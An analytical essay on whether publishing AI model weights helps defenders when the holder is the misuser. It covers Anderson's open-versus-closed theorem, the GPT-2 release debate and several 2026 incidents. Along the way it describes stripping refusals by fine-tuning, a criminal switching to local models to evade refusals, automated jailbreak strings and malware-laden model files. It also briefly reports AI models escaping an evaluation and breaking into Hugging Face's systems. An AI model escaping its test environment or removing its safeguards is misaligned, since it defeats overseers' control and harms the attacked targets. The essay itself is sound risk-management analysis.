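# Who counts as the defender when the holder of an AI model's weights is the misuser

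## The parties: developer, holder, outside attacker and target

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, run and change. Its supporters have argued for decades that this makes it safer, because the people who rely on the code can find and repair its flaws before attackers exploit them. Some AI companies now publish their models for anyone to download, and people have applied the same argument to those models. Whether the argument holds for them depends on who is attacking whom. Two cases that came to light in November 2026 differ on that point.

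On 18 November F5, the company behind the open-source web server Nginx, issued an emergency update for flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. *Critical remote code execution flaws found in Nginx web server* (Jones, 2026) reports that Nginx powers about 225 million websites and that one of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. F5's staff found some of the flaws, and researchers at several other firms found the rest. The flaws were hard to exploit, and F5 had no evidence that anyone had done so. The security advisories on the nginx website list the affected and repaired versions for each flaw. One of the critical flaws, for example, affects versions 1.9.5 to 1.31.8, and a company that runs Nginx can remove it the same day it reads the notice by installing 1.31.9 (or 1.30.7 on the older branch).

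The other case involves a criminal. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, which the security company published on 4 November, describes a lone operator based in Taiwan who used twelve AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, and broke into universities and emergency services. The commercial models the operator tried would help build the infrastructure but refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them. The operator then switched to models that ran on local hardware and could no longer refuse. These were less effective and made many mistakes, but they carried out the tasks that the commercial models had refused. Sending the operator a safer version would not have helped the victims, because the operator had turned to these models to avoid refusals.

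### Weights, models and safeguards

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called its weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that training on many examples sets these numbers, so they hold what the model has learned. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and publishes its weights. A holder is anyone with a copy of the weights.

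A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. People send it requests through a website or an API (an interface that lets programs communicate), without access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Many people call such models "open source", but this is usually inaccurate. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves that term for models whose other essential parts, such as training data and source code, are also public. It notes continuing disagreement about which parts must be public.

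A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Developers can usefully release such filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a holder can trivially disable them by running the model without them.

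Trained refusals take more effort to remove. One way to remove them is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. A holder might use it to add behaviour, by training on text in a language that the developer neglected, or to take behaviour away, by training on examples that teach the model to stop refusing. Both take far less skill and computing power than training a new model. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of effort it withstands from someone who can change the weights.

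A holder who wants a model without refusals does not have to remove its safeguards personally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, warns that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish the result for ordinary users to run. Such copies are easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as free of safeguards.

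### The powers a developer loses

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a user's access and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of these things with that copy.

The developer loses monitoring first, because a holder who runs a model on a private machine sends the developer nothing. Many holders want this privacy. NTIA mentions health care and finance, where organisations may not want to share their data with an AI company. The same privacy hides misusers, so the developer cannot tell them from other holders.

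The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues observe, the correction helps only where the people downstream choose to adopt it. The developer of a hosted model can correct it for everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could roll the change back for all users because they reached the model through its servers.

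A developer cannot revoke access to a model once its weights have been released. It can ask Hugging Face to take the model down, but people who already have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, so there was no central site to ask. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo a release.

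A developer that hosts its model can choose who uses it as well as revoke access. It can offer selective access, giving a powerful model to vetted defenders while withholding it from the public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns. A developer can also start with selective access and publish the weights later, but it can no longer choose the model's users once the weights are public.

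Control over hosted models is only partial, and it can be partial for downloaded models too. NTIA acknowledges that users get round the safeguards of hosted models too, with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning them through an API. The largest open-weight models usually need a commercial data centre, so a cloud company may have some control over a copy that the developer no longer controls.

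### What the person running the copy wants

F5 has hardly any of these powers either. It cannot watch every server that runs the free version of Nginx, force an update onto a stranger's machine or take back the code. Its patch works because the people who run those servers want it. A published model is like a published web server in this respect, so the intention of the person running the software, rather than openness alone, explains why a patch helps in one of the November cases and would be useless in the other.

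In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, responded to NTIA's request for comments on open models. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons* summarises CISA's response, which classifies the harms a model can do by whether its deployer, "the entity that runs the model", intends them. Intended harms include using the model to carry out cyberattacks or to make sexual images of people without their consent. CISA's example of a harm the deployer wants to prevent is a security vulnerability in a model used by an operator of critical infrastructure.

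The two kinds of harm call for different remedies. CISA expects deployers who seek harm to get around many of the protections in the model, so it looks to other measures. Developers can filter training data so that a widely distributed model never learns certain skills, society can support victims, and software makers can build products that resist common attacks, whether or not an AI model is behind the attacks. Protections in the model are more practical when the deployer wants to prevent the harm, because the deployer then has no reason to remove them. CISA also sees a use for transparency in these cases, as with other software, because outsiders who can study how a developer trained a model can gain some confidence that it contains no hidden flaws. They can learn much less from the weights without the training data.

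CISA's term "deployer" covers both a hospital and a criminal running a model, which makes it awkward in an argument about who is defending whom. Here, a deployer is a holder who runs the model in a product or organisation and wants it to behave well. A misuser is a holder who runs it to cause harm. The target is the person or organisation that a misuser sets out to harm, and may or may not hold the weights. An outside attacker attacks a system that someone else runs.

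The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes malicious use from malfunction, and Tse and colleagues distinguish misuse from accidents. But "malfunction" and "accident" both suggest that nobody meant any harm, and a deployer may suffer harm that someone else planned. CISA's test handles this case better because it depends only on what the person running the model wants.

The test works less well for a holder who does not much care. A shop that runs a cheap chatbot may not want it to give dangerous advice, yet may never take the time to install a better version. Such neglect is common with ordinary software too. It leaves flaws in place that a willing deployer would have repaired, but a neglectful holder still differs from one who would undo the repair.

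None of this is unique to AI. CISA recalls a long debate over open-source security tools, which help people test their own systems but also help criminals break into other people's. The operator in the Acronis case used such tools alongside the altered models. Some people have always used software to do harm. The argument that openness makes software safer is mostly about the other users, who want the programs they run to be sound.

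### Five cases

Security engineers deal with such confusions by writing down a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what they can reach and what needs protection. Zhang complains that AI developers often leave their assumptions about the adversary unstated or describe them inconsistently, which makes their safety tests hard to interpret and compare. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes of the attacker before testing begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For a published model, the threat model also has to state who the defender is and whether they have any control over the running copy.

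The Nginx update and the Taiwanese operator supply two threat models. Three more incidents from 2026 supply the rest.

In one case, the target itself used public weights. AI models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security team first asked hosted models to analyse the attack logs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of live attack commands. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises having a local or open-weight model ready for such work. A defender in this position wants its own systems repaired but may have good reason to decline a model update that brings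 stricter refusals.

In another case, the holders were the targets. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Not every download necessarily led to an infection, so there may have been fewer victims. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model file. Later the attacker altered the template that wraps each prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through something they obtain from a supplier. The malware was in the file and its template, and the learned weights were harmless. But weights can also carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only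 when a secret trigger is present.

The last incident resembles an ordinary break-in. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes attackers who built an AI agent that takes over models left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. This could happen to a company that runs an open-weight chatbot on a badly secured server, even if the company meant no harm.

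| Case | Attacker | Defender | Who controls the running copy | Does that person want a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider attacks open-source software | Outside attacker | The organisation running the software, with help from its maintainers and researchers | The organisation running the software | Yes |
| A misuser runs an altered copy of a model | The misuser | In dispute: the target, or the developer before release | The misuser | No |
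| A target uses public weights to defend itself | An intruder in the target's systems | The target | The target | Yes for its own systems, but perhaps not stricter refusals in the model |
| A deployer runs backdoored weights | Whoever planted the backdoor | The deployer | The deployer | Yes, once it knows of the backdoor |
| An outsider attacks a deployed open-weight chatbot | Outside attacker | The deployer | The deployer, unless the attacker takes over | Yes |

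People on both sides of the debate about open models speak of "defenders" without specifying who they are. The security engineer Ross Anderson does the same in his theorem that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under idealised conditions. The defender of a web server is whoever runs it. With a published model, the defender could be a deployer worried about a backdoor, a target who has never downloaded the model, a target who runs a copy to fight off an intruder, or the developer who must decide whether to publish it. The claim that openness helps defenders could therefore refer to any of these parties.

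## The case that openness helps defenders

The idea that security should survive publication is older than software. In an 1883 survey of military cryptography, the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs proposed six principles for cipher systems. According to *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the second principle is that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble. The third is that users must be able to easily change the key, the short secret that locks and unlocks messages. The sender and receiver then only have to keep the key secret, and they can replace it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later condensed the idea to "the enemy knows the system".

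Kerckhoffs told designers to assume their design would leak, but he did not tell them to publish it. Supporters of open-source software go further and argue that publication makes a system stronger. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known version of this argument in the late 1990s in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. The chapter describes how Linus Torvalds ran the early development of Linux, the free operating system.

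Raymond's slogan is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He means that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Each user strains the program in different ways and examines it with different tools, so a bug that baffles one person may be simple to another. The work is also easy to divide, because people hunting for bugs have to talk to a coordinator but hardly at all to each other. The volunteers are self-selected: they use the software, have taken the trouble to learn how it works, and have tried to produce a fix.

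Torvalds corrected Raymond by pointing out that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and he thought finding it was harder. The argument for openness therefore involves both finding and fixing bugs, and the Linux project did both quickly. In 1991 Torvalds sometimes released a new version of the kernel, the core of the system, more than once a day. These releases gave users the fixes and spared them from hunting for bugs that somebody had already found.

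Raymond's evidence is that Linux did not collapse under its own complexity, but Linux is only one project, and an unusually popular one. Publicly available code sometimes goes unread, as the decade-old Nginx flaw shows.

Kerckhoffs' principle and Raymond's slogan both depend on news of a weakness reaching someone who controls the system at risk and wants to repair it. A sender who learns that the enemy has the key can change it, and a company that learns of a bug in Linux can install the corrected version. Otherwise, publication would inform attackers without giving defenders any way to respond.

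Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software readily helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers could often have found the flaw without help, so secrecy protects little. They also discuss the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasts open-source code, which outsiders can help improve, with a minefield, which an army keeps secret because it has little to learn from outsiders about where its mines are.

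### Anderson's theorem

Opponents of open-source software can reply to Raymond that attackers can also search the code for flaws. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that the two effects cancel because, under standard assumptions about how software improves with testing, anything that makes flaws easier or harder to find helps or hinders attackers and defenders equally. His later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, sets out the assumptions and exceptions more fully.

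The model comes from engineers who study software reliability. Testers find the most obvious bugs first. A bug that makes the program fail every ten minutes on average will turn up after about ten minutes, and rarer bugs take longer. After a million hours, testers should have found most of the bugs that cause a failure more often than once in a million hours. The program therefore becomes more reliable roughly in proportion to the testing:

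E ≈ K/t

Here E is the probability that the next test causes a security failure, t is the amount of testing so far, and K is a constant that reflects the initial quality of the code, with better code having a lower K. To halve this probability, testers have to double the total amount of testing.

Progress is slow because a large program has bugs with very different failure rates, and testing leaves the rare ones behind. Any particular bug disappears quickly. If it causes failures at a rate ε, the chance that it survives t tests is e^(−εt), which shrinks exponentially. But Anderson's appendix shows that the number of bugs with a rate near ε is roughly k/ε, where k is a constant, so there are many rare bugs and few common ones. Each bug contributes its rate, ε, multiplied by its chance of having survived, e^(−εt). The ε cancels the 1/ε, and adding up what is left, ∫ k e^(−εt) dε, gives a total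 failure rate of k/t.

Suppose a company keeps its source code secret, which makes bugs λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems.) The secrecy slows the attacker and the testers by the same factor. In t hours, the testers find only as many bugs as they would in t/λ hours with the source. They therefore leave more bugs behind, and an attacker who had the source would encounter failures at a rate of λK/t. The real attacker doesn't have the source and works λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

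If K = 10, t = 1,000 hours and λ = 4, with one test an hour, open code fails at a rate of 10/1,000, or 0.01 per test. Closed code has had only 250 effective hours of testing, which would give a rate of 10/250, or 0.04. But its attacker is four times slower, so the rate is again 0.01.

| Who can read the source | Effective hours of testing | Failure rate if the attacker had the source | Failure rate the attacker really meets |
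|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and attacker | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 250 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Testers only | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The bottom row, which resembles a software company whose own staff can read everything, looks better than openness, but Anderson argues that the advantage shrinks because the staff do only a small part of the testing. A large commercial product may have dozens of paid testers with the source and tens of thousands of outside testers without it. The outsiders' effort soon far exceeds the insiders', even if λ is as high as 100, and the failure rate moves back towards 0.01. A company whose own staff did most of the testing would keep the advantage. A company that hosts an AI model may keep it too, because its staff can examine the weights while outsiders can only send prompts.

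The cancellation depends on four assumptions:

1. There are enough bugs for statistics to apply.
2. The bugs are independent and identically distributed, so finding one gives no clue to the others.
3. Testers and attackers discover bugs at random.
4. Somebody fixes each bug as soon as anyone finds it.

Anderson's theorem leaves room for open systems to be better than closed ones, though some people read it as ruling this out. "I have not proved that open and closed systems are always equivalent," he said. He compared his result with a theorem that the usual types of auction all raise the same amount on average under ideal conditions. Governments that sold radio spectrum to phone companies found that small differences in the rules greatly affected how much they raised. Britain and Denmark raised huge sums, while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. The auction theorem is still useful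 because a designer who knows the ideal conditions knows where to look for trouble. Anderson wanted people to use his theorem the same way, by asking what breaks the symmetry between open and closed systems in a particular case.

Some of the breaks Anderson found favour attackers. Imagine a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours looking has roughly a one in a thousand chance of having found that particular bug first. Anderson reports that the security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this that, if bugs are independent, publishing and fixing them may do net harm. Patched copies are hardly any safer, because so many other bugs remain, and unpatched copies become trivial to attack.

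Bugs that are not independent can also favour attackers. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs with the same kind of cryptographic processor for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks on it in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Attackers and volunteers also do not search at random. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and Anderson doubts that they would study the Linux drivers for smartcards as closely as an enemy government might. Fixes also come late. By one count, IBM repaired bugs in its mainframes the eighth time somebody reported them.

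Other breaks favour openness. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Users of open systems may report problems more often and more usefully, which makes each hour of testing more effective. Anderson saw a hint of this in figures from the early 2000s, when Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so by the formula it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. It was not, so he inferred that better code or better testing had compensated for Linux's smaller user base. This evidence is indirect, because it counts reported flaws rather than the break-ins that followed, but it is the kind that Raymond's argument needs. Given Anderson's analysis, supporters of openness cannot rely on the number of readers alone. They have to show that, for the system in question,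 publication helps the people who will repair it more than the people who will attack it.

### The release debate of 2019

AI researchers borrowed the argument from computer security almost word for word. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means reporting a flaw to the software's maker before making it public.

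OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from security research. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a University of Washington team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and build tools against it. The team published the code, sent the weights of the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone some months later. It argued that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders need to know the attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy does not protect anyone. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, had first criticised OpenAI by arguing that these models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were, and argued that the danger was a reason for openness, as in security research. Two master's students at Brown University replicated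 GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers usually wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the practice of delaying disclosure, borrowed from software security, was a poor fit for GPT-2. The month's delay gives a software maker time to patch a flaw, but GPT-2 had no comparable flaw to repair, since a model that writes fluent text is working as intended. The weakness was in its readers, who tend to trust fluent writing, and no software update can change that. They give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody wants to give up.

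The best argument for releasing Grover is that a model that writes fake news can also help detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this, with reservations. When the Grover team used its detector to filter the model's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect until the team also trained the detector on many such articles. An attacker who has the detector can do the same filtering, which is a reason to keep the detector private. Even a good detector may be hard to use. To catch a cloned voice, for example, someone would have to monitor phone calls and tolerate false alarms about ordinary conversations.

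They also consider who would have had the knowledge without publication. A large platform such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and could probably have worked out the attack itself, so publication does little to help it as a defender. Some hostile states may be equally capable, but publication helps the many weaker attackers who are not. The model's weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model themselves.

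They tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from general features of the technology and do not measure any attacks. They also focus mainly on deliberate misuse. Raymond's argument is more likely to hold for defects in the model itself, which the people running it would be glad to remove.

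### Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux

The best-known version of the argument for open models came from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. When Meta released a new version of its open-weight model Llama in 2024, he compared it with Linux, which started behind the closed Unix systems of its day and later replaced many of them. He also argued, again from the example of open-source software, that open models are safer than closed ones. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) note in *Open-Access AI*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that he could have argued instead that open models are worth some extra risk.

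Nobel and colleagues think the comparison is partly right. Anyone can attack an open model to see where it fails, check its answers for prejudice, or publish findings that developers of other models can also use. A company with a closed model decides who may test it and how much access they get, and it often keeps the results to itself, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word that the model is safe.

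Meta's practice since then has been less like Linux than the comparison suggests. In August 2026, after a period of keeping its new models closed, it published a small model called Muse Glimmer with a long essay by Zuckerberg. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that the essay mainly warns against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI. Zuckerberg still makes the security argument that defences get patched faster when many developers have access than in a centralised system, as ICT Business reports in *Meta CEO says superintelligence is essential for global economy*. Yet when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

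In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model built for coding and agentic work (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert thinks it is probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. A few days earlier Meta had unveiled its stronger Muse Wonder models, which it kept closed.

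Two details of the October release show how different a model is from an operating system. According to the model card, Meta gave Muse Spark Open the extra training to make it more robust against misuse when somebody runs it without outside guardrails. Torvalds had no reason to do anything similar, because the people who ran Linux were the ones he was trying to protect. The licence also requires users to accept an acceptable-use policy, and companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source forbids restrictions on what people use the software for. Meta evidently expects some holders of its weights to want to misuse them, although Lambert doubts that it will pursue any but egregious violations.

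### What outsiders can find and repair

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 makes a more careful case for outside scrutiny. Tse and colleagues point out that independent researchers can audit an open-weight model for bugs and biases, and can check whether it behaves as its developer says it does. Regulators, civil society groups and companies that build on the model can join in. People who test it by simulating attacks can use the same tools as real attackers, which gives a more realistic picture than sending prompts to a hosted model. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. (Targets can also run such models in their own defence, as Hugging Face did.)

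Tse and colleagues cite scholars who argue that openness helps people find and patch flaws sooner. They add that this depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Raymond's volunteers had both, along with a maintainer who was waiting for their fixes. Z.AI has an interest in the argument because it publishes its own weights, but the framework openly discusses the drawbacks of publishing them.

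Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 followed the logic of responsible disclosure more closely than OpenAI's 2019 release did. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. The company then broadened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The partners were therefore looking for flaws while Z.AI could still correct them in every copy.

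Outsiders can keep finding flaws in a model once its weights are public, but Nobel and colleagues doubt how well outsiders can explain or repair those flaws without the training data. A programmer who finds a security bug in open-source code can usually trace why it occurs. They contrast this with a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but someone with only the weights can do little more than guess. They compare a model to a cake, which nobody can take apart to learn its exact ingredients and how it was made.

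Repairing a model is harder still. In an open-source project, outsiders can propose changes for the maintainers to merge into the shared version. Intel and AMD regularly do this so that Linux runs well on their chips, and everyone who uses Linux benefits. Outsiders who disagree with the maintainers can copy the project and develop it separately, as Apple did when it built Darwin, the base of macOS, from existing open-source code. Nobel and colleagues argue that neither approach works properly for a model whose training data is secret. Outsiders can't predict how a change will affect the model's behaviour well enough to propose it confidently, and they can't retrain the model from the beginning. A company that finds a deep flaw may have to ask the developer to fix it, much as a customer of a closed model would. If the company makes a small correction itself, it has to repeat the work when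 the developer releases a new version.

They may underrate fine-tuning, which they describe as tinkering. Misusers strip out refusals by fine-tuning without any of the original training data, and a deployer can use the same method to correct bad behaviour. But the result is hard to check. A programmer can read the lines that an Nginx patch changes, whereas fine-tuning may alter billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the flaw is gone or something else has broken. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards, so a deployer who repairs one fault this way may introduce another.

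Developers could answer much of the objection by publishing the training data and code as well. But Nobel and colleagues concede that whatever makes it easier for outsiders to rebuild and improve a model also makes it easier to rebuild it for harm. A partly open model may therefore be safer from misuse than a fully open one, a tradeoff that Linux never faced so sharply.

For models, then, the argument is stronger on finding flaws than on fixing them. Finding them is still a large benefit if Torvalds was right that it is the harder part. It may matter more for models than for most software because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a few open models underlie a large share of applications, and a flaw in one can cause failures in many places at once. Anderson's assumption of independent bugs does not hold there, and the effect could favor attackers or defenders. An attacker who finds the flaw first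 can use it against every company that runs the model, while a researcher who finds it first can warn them all, and the developer can correct it in the next release for everyone willing to install it.

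## The case that the holder is the adversary

A corrected release protects only the people who install it, and a misuser has good reason not to. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the think tank CNAS, contrasts AI models with ordinary software, whose flaws mainly endanger its users. A powerful AI model can also be dangerous because of how its operator chooses to use it, and publishing the weights increases that danger by making the safeguards easier to weaken or remove.

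The full argument has five steps:

1. A model's safeguards against misuse protect other people from the holder.
2. A misuser who has the weights controls the copy that does the harm.
3. The misuser gains by refusing any fix that strengthens the safeguards.
4. Nobody can recall the copy.
5. Flaws that researchers find after release therefore do not protect targets from that copy, even if the developer fixes every one.

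When F5 repairs Nginx, the repair protects the company that installs it. A model's refusal to write malware protects a potential target, not the person who asked for the malware. That target may never have heard of the model and has no say in which version the misuser runs.

A misuser who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards with almost no effort. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, came with a filter for unsafe pictures that a user could remove by deleting one line of code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and is still one of the fullest statements of the case against treating models like software. It also explains why holders may not want updates. An update to ordinary software usually makes it work better and removes flaws that could hurt the user, but a safety update to a model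 often takes something away. People who use an image generator to make nude art, for instance, may keep the old version because the new one refuses, and they may also keep quiet about any flaw that lets them carry on. Raymond's volunteers reported bugs because the bugs annoyed them, whereas a misuser finds a gap in the safeguards useful.

A developer may be unable to recall copies of a model's weights even after a restricted release. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but somebody leaked them to the public within about a week. An open release makes the weights public from the start. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could undo its bad update to GPT-4o, but it cannot undo the release of gpt-oss-120b.

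This conclusion applies only to a copy of the model held by a misuser. Deployers still benefit from the same fixes, and a target may be able to protect itself in ways unrelated to the model. The argument also doesn't establish how many misusers there are or how much harm a given model adds.

Ordinary software has out-of-date copies too. Anderson noted in the early 2000s that most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch. Customers sometimes had a sensible reason to wait, since an update can break a critical system. But a company that leaves its server unpatched carries much of the risk itself, so warnings and better update tools can persuade it to update, whereas a misuser loses nothing by never updating.

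### A copy that stops improving

Anderson's theorem assumes that somebody fixes each bug as soon as anyone finds it. The following extension of his formula, E ≈ K/t, is this report's own. It drops that assumption for one copy of a model and grants, for the sake of argument, that the formula applies to models. A failure here means that a prompt gets the model to help with something its safeguards should have stopped.

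Let K = 10, as in the earlier example, with one test an hour. The developer tests the model for 1,000 hours and publishes it, so every copy fails, by giving harmful help, at a rate of 10/1,000, or about once in 100 attempts. Over the next few years the developer and outside researchers test it for another 9,000 hours, and the developer fixes everything they find. A deployer who installs the fixes now has a copy that fails at a rate of 10/10,000, or about once in 1,000 attempts. The misuser has kept the original, which still fails about once in 100.

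The later testing improves only the deployer's copy, so nothing cancels. The gap also widens as testing continues, and would be a hundredfold after 99,000 further hours, but the target would be no safer from the frozen copy than on the day of release.

The tenfold difference understates the problem, because the testers' findings can help the misuser. Anderson's appendix calculates the number of bugs that testers remove by adding up the failure rate over time. Between hour 1,000 and hour 10,000 this is ∫ (10/t) dt = 10 ln 10, or about 23 bugs. If researchers publish these flaws, as they commonly do with software, the misuser can look one up instead of searching for one, because all of them still work on the frozen copy.

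| Copy | Hours of testing it has benefited from | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any copy on the day of release | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| A deployer's copy with every fix | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| A misuser's frozen copy, if the later flaws stay secret | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| A misuser's frozen copy, if researchers publish the later flaws | 1,000 | Close to 1, using a published flaw |

This is a stronger version of Rescorla's worry that publishing a flaw makes unpatched software trivial to attack. With ordinary software, publication at least pushes people to update. A model developer could keep the flaws secret, but deployers would then have less reason to install the fixes.

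The numbers are illustrative, and real models probably break the formula's assumptions in ways that make the updated copy look better than it is. Anderson assumed that each discovery removes one bug from a limited stock. But Seger and colleagues describe a method that automatically generates an unlimited number of character strings that make a model comply when added to a request, so a developer who blocks 23 of them barely reduces the supply.

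The calculation also assumes a misuser who leaves the model unchanged and searches for prompts that get past its refusals. Some misusers will do that because they lack the skill to do anything else. Others can edit the weights to train the refusals away, so they don't need to search for flaws. Then only the resources needed for the edit matter, not K or t. Researchers studying tamper resistance have measured how far a developer can raise that requirement.

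For the misuser's copy, then, only work done before release counts. To bring every copy down to 0.001, the developer in this example would have to do all 10,000 hours of testing before release, which is ten times as much. Zhang likewise argues that because releases are irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand matters more. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers not only test the model they plan to publish but also judge it by the most dangerous version a well-resourced holder could make by fine-tuning it. They would also set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities than for a hosted model, because the developer cannot choose who downloads the model.

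### Whether a fix exists, spreads and gets used

Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about GPT-2 came from a general framework for deciding whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

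They ask the same two questions about defenders. They also ask how many people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, whether anyone can spread it cheaply, and whether the people who need it will adopt it.

Their examples show how a defence can fail at different points. Knowing about a virus does not always lead to a cure, and there is no vaccine for HIV. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. A solution existed, but it meant giving up master keys, which are useful, and changing locks by hand all over the world. At the other extreme, the owner of a website can fix a flaw in one place and protect every visitor immediately.

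Seger and colleagues apply these factors to the release of models and doubt that good solutions will often exist. Like Nobel and colleagues, they think many failures are hard to trace to their source, and some faults, such as bias, may be impossible to remove completely. A model also cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from hostile text inserted into its input, which makes some attacks hard to block. They also do not expect the solutions that do exist to reach everyone. Even people who build on ordinary open-source software more often than not fail to install patches, and many do not know that a patch exists.

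These are differences of degree, and better research or automatic updates could narrow them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, people fail to adopt a solution because it is expensive or inconvenient, but a misuser would refuse even a perfect fix that was free and took a second to install. So the answer to Shevlane and Dafoe's last question depends on whom the developer is asking to adopt the fix. A target might gladly accept a repair to its own systems, and companies that make DNA to order might agree to screen what their customers buy, a measure Tse and colleagues mention. But when a misuser runs the model on their own machine, no one else can apply a fix to it.

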